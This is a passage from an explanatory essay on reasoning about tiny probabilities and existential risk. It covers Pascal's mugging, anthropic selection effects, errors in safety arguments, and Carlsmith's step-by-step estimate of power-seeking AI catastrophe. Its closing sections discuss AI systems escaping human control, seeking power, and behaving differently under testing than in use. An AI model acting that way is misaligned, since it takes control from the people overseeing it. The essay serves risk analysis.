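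A more promising version of rounding down depends on where a probability comes from. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates low objective chances from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. Someone could then take seriously a lottery with known odds of one in a billion and still round the probability that the mugger has magic powers down to zero. But most estimates of existential risk are also credences of the second kind, so it is still difficult to decide where to put the threshold for rounding down.

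### A limit on value

Another way to refuse the mugger is to put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. If no number of happy days can be worth more than, say, ten billion times the value of one, Pascal's one-in-10^16 chance is worth at most a millionth of a happy day. In expected value theory, such a ceiling is the only way to avoid fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas test the idea of a ceiling on value with a coin toss. The first option gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, so the first option is better. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe, since the millionth year of torture seems as bad as the first.

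Extinction still matters if value has a ceiling. If the whole future were worth at most a trillion lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth up to ten billion lives. The ceiling mainly affects Bostrom's calculations with minute probabilities, where a reduction of 10^-20 would be worth almost nothing.

### Less credence for larger claims

Pascal's answer about the 20,000 livres suggests solving the problem by lowering the probability as the promise grows, without giving up expected value. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* quotes a related proposal that the economist Robin Hanson made in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He suggested that what happens to huge numbers of people has little connection with what any random person claims to be able to do. If the chance that a stranger controls the fate of *N* people is at most about 1/*N*, the expected number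 of victims is never more than about one, however large a number the stranger names.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a broader argument in 2011 about estimates of how much good a project does. A sensible person combines each estimate with a prior, meaning what she believed about such projects beforehand, and gives less weight to the less reliable of the two. For illustration, suppose that projects usually do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and that someone estimates 1,000 units for a new one, with a standard error of 1,000. If both follow a bell curve, each gets a weight of one over its variance, and the combined estimate is

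(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001) / (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001.

An estimate of a million units with an error of a million would move the answer even less, to 1.000001, so a very high guess is almost useless as evidence.

Much depends on the shape of the prior. A bell curve practically rules out projects a thousand times better than average, but the eradication of smallpox suggests that a few exist. The penalty can also be too strict. If a claim about 3↑↑↑↑3 people has a prior probability of one in 3↑↑↑↑3, no evidence a human could collect would make it believable. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, because that would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop.

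Bostrom's largest estimate of future lives, 10^52, is much smaller than this, and ordinary evidence can overcome odds of 10^52 to one. Any particular sequence of 173 coin tosses has a probability of about 10^-52, yet someone who writes the results down is right to trust the record. A strong prior against holding the fate of 10^52 people therefore justifies asking for good evidence about AI or pandemics, but not dismissing that evidence.

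### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather save ten lives for certain than toss a coin to save either none or twenty-one. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for this by replacing each probability *p* with a function *r*(*p*). A chance *p* of a gain *u*, and otherwise nothing, is worth

*r*(*p*) × *u*.

A risk-averse person could use *r*(*p*) = *p*², so that a probability of 1/2 counts as 1/4 and Pascal's 10^-16 counts as 10^-32. Pascal would then turn down an offer of 10^18 happy days but accept one of more than 10^32. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this kind of risk aversion doesn't prevent fanaticism unless utility also has an upper limit.

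The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has used Buchak's theory to argue that a risk-averse person who cares about everyone's welfare could have reason to hasten extinction rather than prevent it. Survival is the risky option, because the future might contain vast suffering as well as vast happiness, while extinction rules out both.

Suppose, for example, that if humanity survives, its future has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the good future gets a weight of 0.49 and the bad one gets the remaining 0.51, so survival is worth 49 − 51 = −2, slightly worse than extinction. A larger future doesn't make survival better than extinction, since it multiplies the good and bad values by the same factor.

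The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the chance of a good future is 80%, survival is worth 28 even to this risk-averse person. The example also leaves out the harm that extinction would do to people alive today. Pettigrew's argument shows that adding risk aversion does not by itself make the case for preventing extinction more secure, though the argument does not show that extinction would be good.

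Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues against such rules. Over a long series of decisions, the risks tend to cancel out, so all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to have chosen the option with the highest expected value every time. This argument is persuasive for a health charity that makes thousands of grants, but less so for extinction, since humanity has only one future.

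### How fast influence fades

Before deciding whether to act on a tiny probability, it helps to know how tiny it is. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney tries to calculate this for longtermism, the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. A charity has $1 million to spend. It can buy vitamin A supplements for children, which would save 333 lives at about $3,000 each, or about 10,000 years of healthy life. Or it can try to make human extinction less likely.

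Tarsney estimates the effect of the second option from the bottom up. Suppose that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for the next thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving them would rise by one percentage point. That would take about 10^16 hours of work. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or 2 × 10^-12 of the total, so it raises the chance of survival by

*p* = 0.01 × 2 × 10^-12 = 2 × 10^-14.

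Tarsney regards this as far too pessimistic, since early work on a neglected problem should achieve more than average. He compares it with Benjamin Todd's 2017 estimate that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At that rate, $1 million would cut the risk by 10^-7, five million times as much as under the pessimistic figure.

The benefit then has to last. Tarsney allows for events after the first thousand years that would cancel it, such as a later catastrophe that kills everyone anyway, or the arrival of another civilisation that would have replaced humanity if it had died out. If these happen at an average rate *r* per year, the chance that the benefit survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*). The expected value of the project is

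*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ × *n*(*t*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *v*ₑ is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, *v*ₛ is the value of a year around one other star, and *n*(*t*) is the number of stars that settlers have reached. They spread in all directions, so *n*(*t*) grows roughly with the cube of time.

The exponential eventually dominates whatever the value of *r*, but a lower *r* lets more value accumulate first. Within our galaxy, the value from other stars is roughly proportional to 1/*r*^4, so dividing *r* by ten multiplies that value by 10,000. If 300 million people live around an average star, the project does more good than the vitamins when *r* is below the 1.3% per century that Thorstad quoted. At 0.13% it does about 10,000 times as much good, and at 13% about a ten-thousandth as much.

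If humanity stays on Earth with a population of ten billion, the threshold is much lower, and the same *p* gives the project the advantage only when *r* is below about two in a million per century.

Nobody knows *r*, and Chappell's point about averages applies here too. In the expected value, a 1% credence in 0.13% per century would far outweigh a 99% credence in 1.3%. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of outcomes of enormous value.

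### Is AI risk a mugging?

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* points out that large stakes alone don't make a mugging, because the probability must also be minute. Critics sometimes apply the term to concern about AI because the stakes are so large, but many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent or more. A person who ignores every risk below one in a thousand would still have to take that risk seriously.

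The probability that one donor or one project prevents the catastrophe is much smaller, and the donor's decision depends on this number. At Todd's rate, $10 billion would lower the risk from 5% to 4.9%, and $1 million would lower it by one in ten million. Among the eight billion people now alive, that $1 million would save 800 lives on average, compared with 333 for the vitamins, so the argument doesn't depend on future generations. The two options would save the same number of lives if $1 million reduced the risk by about 4 × 10^-8. With Tarsney's lower bound, the same money would save less than a thousandth of a life among people now alive, and the argument would depend on the number of future lives.

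Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth for work on AI safety. Some projects may increase the risk, for example by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. If a project is 51% likely to lower the risk by some amount and 49% likely to raise it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 2% of that amount.

Contributing to a credible joint effort is quite different from paying the mugger, even when both have only a small chance of making the difference. The Forum's entry compares work on existential risk with voting, where a single vote hardly ever decides the result but millions of votes do. Governments and companies could plausibly change the risk from AI by whole percentage points if they all worked seriously on safety, but the chance that the mugger's magic is real would still be 10^-16 if everyone paid him.

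This defence doesn't cover every appeal to existential risk. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and argues from realistic credences that everyday actions could affect the future of humanity. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a one-in-10^40 chance that buying the pint prevents extinction has an expected value of a trillion lives. Humanity wouldn't be noticeably safer even if many people bought pints together, so the argument relies entirely on the number of future lives.

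### Rival hypotheses

Even a serious proposal has to compete with others that have similar stakes, and Kent's paper shows how easily such proposals arise. He suspects that quantum theory is incomplete and that a deeper theory might allow much more powerful computers, which could transform AI. He would like humans to make this discovery while they can still steer how AI develops, a period that may last 30 years or less.

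| Hypothesis | Kent's credence |
|---|---|
| Gravity is not a quantum force | 25% |
| Measurements beyond those of quantum theory are possible | 10% |
| They allow much more powerful computing in theory | 4% |
| They do so in the medium term | 1% |

Kent assigns another 1% credence to the idea that undiscovered laws connected with consciousness allow more powerful computing. He argues that credences a thousand times smaller would still justify research, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging means people should count much less of the impact.

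Suppose we accept his figure of one in 100,000. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that a research programme would make the discovery in time, a 10% chance that humans would otherwise have missed it, and a 10% chance that humans making it first would prevent an existential catastrophe. The product is 10^-8, so with Bostrom's smallest estimate of 10^16 future lives, the programme is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Specialists in other fields could construct similar chains. Since they would all use the same 10^16, it cancels out when the programmes are compared, and the ranking depends on small probabilities that nobody has measured.

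Kent recognizes the difficulty and calls for a "horizon scan" of other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is similar or higher. He also asks for a lower bound on the probability and an upper bound on the impact, but these don't give a lower or upper bound on the product of probability and impact. A cautious case for funding would need lower bounds on both.

The scan would also have to include hypotheses with the opposite implication. If new physics made AI much more powerful, an early discovery could lead to a dangerous system before anyone knew how to control it. The same 1% credence could then support a ban on the research instead of a larger budget. To choose between them, we would have to know whether human control over the discovery would reduce the danger more than making the discovery earlier would increase it.

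## The Tegmark–Bostrom bound and what survival can show

Kent had to rely on judgement for his credences because undiscovered physics has no track record. We seem to have better evidence about dangers as old as the Earth, because none of them has destroyed it. Life has existed here for nearly four billion years. If some natural process typically wiped out life on a planet within a few million years, we would be extremely lucky to be here.

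But nobody can look back on a past in which everyone died. Any people still alive on a very dangerous planet see the same unbroken history as people on a safe one. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only surviving observers can collect evidence. Philosophers and physicists still disagree about how much it weakens the evidence from survival.

### A limit from the Earth's date of birth

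Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might create a small black hole, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. An even worse possibility was vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time, yet the Earth and the Moon are still here. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark objected that this survival proves little. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still be in a region that had escaped.

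Tegmark and Bostrom looked instead for evidence from places whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter in the past 4.6 billion years. If one had, we could still detect its gravitational pull on the others. Astronomers also see many stars that are more than ten billion years old. These observations limit how likely most of the dangers can be, but not vacuum decay, because it travels as fast as the light that would warn us of it.

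For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets are older. Suppose that half of them form five billion years after the Big Bang and half form at nine billion, and that vacuum decay strikes a given region once every billion years on average. A late planet can form only if its region survives four billion years longer, which has a chance of e^−4, or about 1.8%. About one observer in 56 would then live on a late planet, compared with half of observers if there were no vacuum decay.

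In the real calculation, *τ* is the average time between sterilising events in a region, and *f*(*t*) is the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t* after the Big Bang, taken from an astronomical model. The formation dates that observers find then follow

*f*(*t*) × e^(−*t*/*τ*),

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The time that intelligent life needs to evolve drops out, because it affects early and late planets equally. The shorter *τ* is, the more unusual a planet as late as ours becomes. Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out values below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99% and 1.1 billion at 99.9%. Their headline result of at most one event per billion years is the last of these, rounded.

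A confidence level of 99.9% means that if the events were more frequent than the limit, fewer than one observer in a thousand would find that their planet formed as late as Earth did. The probability that the limit is correct also depends on how plausible frequent vacuum decay was to begin with, so it need not be 99.9%. The paper's conclusion that annihilation from such causes is highly unlikely during the next billion years is too strong, because at one event every 1.1 billion years, the chance of at least one in that time is about 60%. The limit is still reassuring for the coming century, for which it puts the risk at no more than about one in ten million.

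In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Adrian Kent identified a serious mistake in the first version of the argument. An asteroid can only destroy a planet that already exists. By any given age, a planet that formed late has had no more time to be hit than one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date provides no information about dangers of this kind. It is informative only if the danger also destroys the places where planets would later form, as vacuum decay does. In the revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and need the formation date only for vacuum decay.

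The limit does not apply to nuclear war, engineered viruses or other dangers that people create. Colliders are an exception because nature performs similar experiments. A safety report for the collider at Brookhaven in New York suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as the collider was, so Tegmark and Bostrom divided their limit by 1,000 and got an annual risk of at most 10^-12. Kent replied that under the report's most cautious assumptions the factor was only ten. He also disputed that 10^-12 is reassuringly small. It amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death a year among people now alive, but to an expected loss of 10,000 lives a year if we use Bostrom's smallest estimate of 10^16 future lives.

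### The anthropic shadow

Some kinds of catastrophe don't always kill everyone, so survivors can find traces of past ones. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that those traces are misleadingly rare. For example, if 1,000 planets with intelligent life each have a 10% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in a certain period, about 100 will have one. If an eruption kills all observers 90% of the time, about 90 of those planets will lose their observers. Of the roughly 910 planets that still have observers, only about ten will have an eruption in their past. That is 1.1%, about a ninth of the true rate.

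In general, if the event has probability *P* and kills all observers with probability *Q*, survivors find it in their past with a frequency of

*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

The paper uses *Q* for the chance of survival, so its formula looks different. In its example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Survivors then see an eruption frequency of one in eleven, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of survival approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

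They expected the bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very large solar flares. We cannot find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the past million years, because humans would not have survived the impact. The bias is smaller when there is evidence that doesn't depend on what has happened to the Earth. Astronomers can, for example, count asteroids through telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies.

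Their best candidate for a narrow escape was the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. Later evidence makes this doubtful. People in South Africa flourished before and after the eruption. If humans had survived only by luck, other species should have suffered too, but most of the other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

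### Counting survival as evidence

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is necessary, because a long history without extinction is evidence that the danger is small. An earlier Effective Altruism Forum post, *against anthropic shadow*, suggested that the uncorrected estimate was probably fine, though its writer acknowledged a high chance of having missed something.

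Suppose there are a million planets where the chance of an eruption in each period is 10%, and another million where it is 1%. As before, an eruption is fatal 90% of the time.

| | Dangerous planets (10%) | Safer planets (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after 100 periods | 80 | 405,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one eruption on record | 30 | 37,000 |

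Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors on dangerous planets find about one eruption per hundred periods instead of ten, but there are hardly any such survivors. Someone who finds one eruption in a hundred periods and doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should be more than 99.9% confident that it is one of the safer ones. Her best estimate of the eruption rate is the rate she observes, about 1%.

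The mathematics is the same as for tossing a coin. In *n* periods with *k* eruptions, none of them fatal, the probability of the whole record is proportional to

*P*^*k* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*) × (1 − *Q*)^*k*.

The last factor does not depend on *P*, so it does not affect the estimate. Thomas argues that the earlier papers commit base-rate neglect because they start from the fact of survival without accounting for how probable it was.

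Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian whose survival doesn't depend on events on Earth. She studies Earth's geology and sees that no eruption has killed everyone. She could have seen a dead planet, so nobody would object if she concluded that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has read the same geological reports. He could not have found a dead Earth, but Thomas sees no reason for that to matter when Jack and Jill have the same evidence about eruptions.

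The argument is convincing for hazards that differ from planet to planet. It is more controversial when a law of nature sets the rate, as it would for vacuum decay. In that case the two columns of the table describe two possible universes, only one of which exists, and in a large enough universe some observers will survive either way. Whether we should favour the safer universe depends on whether our survival counts as evidence for it. Thomas thinks it does, but acknowledges that others will disagree. Tegmark and Bostrom in effect took the existence of observers for granted and asked only how late their planets would have formed.

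The choice makes little difference to Tegmark and Bostrom's limit. Thomas treats all 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence and gets a minimum *τ* of 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, compared with their 2.5 billion. At 99.9% confidence, the minimum is about 2.0 billion years instead of 1.1 billion. If Thomas is right, the evidence supports a slightly tighter limit on the risk than theirs.

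### How long humans have lasted

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's own survival so far to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including undiscovered ones. The paper assumes a constant hazard rate. A rate is implausible if it would have made our surviving this long extremely unlikely.

| Record | Annual risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting so long | Annual risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
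|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual natural extinction risk is almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000 and likely to be below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits come to about 0.7% and 0.1%. The survival record of the whole genus Homo implies that the risk per century is probably below about 1 in 8,700, which fits well with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural risks.

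They also tested whether an observation selection effect could have distorted the result. Humans could not date fossils until they had language, writing and science, so every scientist might be bound to find a long past. But if these abilities have the same small chance of appearing each year, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however small that chance is. If humans typically died out within a thousand years, the few groups that developed science would have done so unusually early, and their scientists would find a history of about a thousand years rather than 200,000.

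The evidence disappears only if science always takes the same time to develop, or very nearly so. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With an extinction rate of one in 10,000 years, a species that needed 200,000 years to develop science would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving that long. (They give 1 in 200 million, a small slip.) Anyone who thinks humanity was that lucky has to explain why it couldn't have developed science early by similar luck. Modern behaviour also appeared at very different times in different places. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago. By Thomas's reasoning the test was unnecessary, but Thomas accepts the original limits.

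Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and typical extinction rates for mammals are well within the limits. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate how a newer danger can exceed them, using President Kennedy's estimate of the chance of nuclear war in 1962. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, his lower figure of one in three meant an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious limit.

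### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived a more ambitious argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. It uses only the number of people born so far. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, puts this number at about 60 billion and compares two histories, one with 200 billion people in total and one with 200 trillion. If each of us reasons as a random sample of everyone who will ever live, being born about 60 billionth is 1,000 times as likely in the shorter history. Someone who first gave the shorter history a 10% probability should then raise it to about 99%.

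The main reply is that the longer history also contains 1,000 times as many people, so any given person is 1,000 times as likely to exist in it. The two factors cancel, and the credence returns to 10%. Olum accepts this reply, but Ćirković rejects it in *Is Many Likelier than Few?* One difficulty is that the same reasoning favours any theory that fills the universe with more observers, whatever astronomers find. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) call this the "Presumptuous Philosopher" problem in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. The disagreement about vacuum decay also arises from the question of whether one's own existence is evidence.

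Some researchers still accept the doomsday argument. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of it to put the annual risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2%, or about 18% per century at a constant rate. Such an estimate contains no information about viruses, weapons or AI, so it cannot help anyone decide which risk to work on.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Kent's correction shows that careful physicists can make mistakes about very small risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much the possibility of a mistake should change the estimate itself. A report that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is

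*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the risk of disaster is also one in 1,000. Then

*P*(*X*) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6.

The total risk is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Lowering the report's figure would therefore hardly reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If the report gave a figure that low and had the same chance of a flaw, the total risk would still be one in a million.

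A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. From the rate at which journals retract biomedical papers, one analysis estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues look for mistakes in three places:

- **The theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the interior.
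- **The model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- **The calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In hospitals, where a slip can kill a patient, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong.

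Each additional step in an argument is another chance to make a mistake. An influential analysis for the Brookhaven collider put the risk from strangelets below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it reported.

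Ord and colleagues point out that the Brookhaven collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case had ignored observation selection effects. If Thomas is right, that was not much of a flaw, and Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was the mistake. Either way, the example shows that a respected journal can publish an error about a risk to the whole planet.

The weakest part of the calculation is the risk of disaster if the argument fails. A proof of safety can contain a mistake and still reach a true conclusion. If the risk given a flaw is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total is only about 2 × 10^-9, twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea of this number, but they put the burden of proof on the people running the experiment. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider,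 and the chance of a flaw in its safety report is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They think assuming this without further argument is overconfident.

Independent arguments reduce the problem. A later analysis of the collider gave three reasons not to worry about black holes. They should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would long ago have stopped ones created by cosmic rays, and it is still here. If they were stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will otherwise last, or would already have destroyed very dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each reason had a 1% chance of being mistaken, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. Arguments that share a theory are not fully independent,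 so the real chance is probably higher.

Doubt about an argument could lower a moderate risk estimate, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other estimate is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, which nobody can prove safe. No known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so *not* dropping the pencil seems equally risky and the two possibilities balance. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in the main example is 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about 10^-7, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

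### From colliders to AI

The record of human survival limits the risk of natural extinction but not the risk from AI, because there was no AI during almost all of the past 200,000 years. AI also has no natural equivalent to observe, as particle accelerators do in cosmic-ray collisions. A new survival record would take a long time to become useful, as it does for biological attacks. If humanity survived ten years with highly capable AI, an annual extinction risk of 1% would still be entirely plausible. AI systems also change every few months, so safe years with weaker systems are poor evidence about stronger ones.

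Selection effects do weaken one argument about AI, which is that evolution produced human intelligence without any plan, and this suggests that engineers could build something similar. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1,000, everyone who considers the question lives on a planet where it did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Carl Shulman and Bostrom tried to defend the argument in 2012. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved some of the abilities associated with intelligence separately from humans. We could have existed without them, so their abilities are unbiased evidence that evolution can produce such traits fairly easily, at least once there are animals.

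Doubt about one's own model also applies well to AI risk. Suppose a company calculates a one in a million annual chance that its AI system will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. If the calculation has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the annual risk in that case is 1%, the total annual risk is about 1 in 2,000. Using several safety tests would help, but not if they all rely on the same assumption, such as that the system behaves the same way in a test as in real use, because one mistake could then make all of them unreliable.

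Most estimates for AI are much higher than those for colliders, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' figures from 0% to almost 100%. When an estimate is high, doubt about the model can lower it. Suppose that someone's argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and that without it she would say 5%. Her overall credence should be

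0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5% = 36.5%.

The same applies to estimates built from AI-specific steps, such as Carlsmith's six-step estimate of catastrophe. Someone who is very confident of safety has to make the opposite adjustment. If an estimate of 0% has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is wrong, the adjusted estimate is 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths among people now alive.

Experiments can remove some of this doubt. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, and comparing those predictions with what happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes measuring narrower probabilities, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and the chance that they can stop it once they have detected it. If tests showed a 90% chance of detection and an 80% chance of stopping the behaviour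 after that, people would prevent harm 72% of the time under the conditions of the test. To calculate a probability of extinction from this figure, an analyst would still have to judge how often such behaviour will occur in future systems, whether the percentages will hold for them, and how often a failure would be irreversible.

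## Carlsmith's six-step estimate of AI catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the standard attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe step by step. Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take control away from humanity by 2070. He broke the question into six steps, gave each a credence and multiplied them. Surveys and tournaments that collect one overall number show how much people disagree, and estimates for each step can also show which steps they disagree about.

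### From 65% to 5%

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a fairly accurate model of what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

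| Step, by 2070 | Credence, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing perhaps $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
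| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith did not defend his forecast for step 1 in detail. He gave step 2 80% because planning is useful for many tasks, though he thought that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do those tasks instead. He was torn on step 3. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can observe, which gives them little direct control over a system's aims, but penalising every visible attempt to seek power might help a lot. For step 4, he expected warning signs from weaker systems first, but doubted that every company and country would heed them. Step 5 is a large jump from step 4, because step 4's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

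Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. When he entered low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the six steps. Setting steps 1 and 2 to 100% would have raised the original product only to 9.9%, so he must also have raised the probability of a later step or given more weight to disasters that the six steps don't cover.

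### Why the conditions matter

For any two events *A* and *B*,

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*).

This rule is exact whether or not the events are independent. Using the plain probability of *B* instead of the probability of *B* given *A* can give a wrong answer.

Suppose that there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, each of three dangerous steps has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful world each has a 10% chance. Someone who does not know which world this is should give each step, taken alone, a 50% chance. Multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably a careless one, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If that happens too, the chance of the third is 89%. The correct answer is

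0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%,

nearly three times as high.

Carelessness could link Carlsmith's steps in the same way. If companies have released systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards and government oversight are probably weak, which makes step 5 more likely. But the same disaster could make step 5 less likely by frightening governments into action, as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. The 40% for step 5 has to reflect both effects.

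### How extra steps lower the answer

Even people who know the rule find it hard to apply. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump no more than a 50% chance at each stage, which made the chance of passing all six at most about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance of nomination at 75%. Silver may still have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance, but he probably erred by judging the last two stages without considering how strong a candidate must be to have passed the first four.

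People also tend to give middling probabilities. Three steps at 50% give 12.5%, while six give 1.6%. In principle, splitting a step doesn't change the total, since the 40% for step 5 could become two steps of about 63%. But someone who is unsure about both halves and gives each 50% gets 25% for step 5, which lowers the total from 5.1% to 3.2%.

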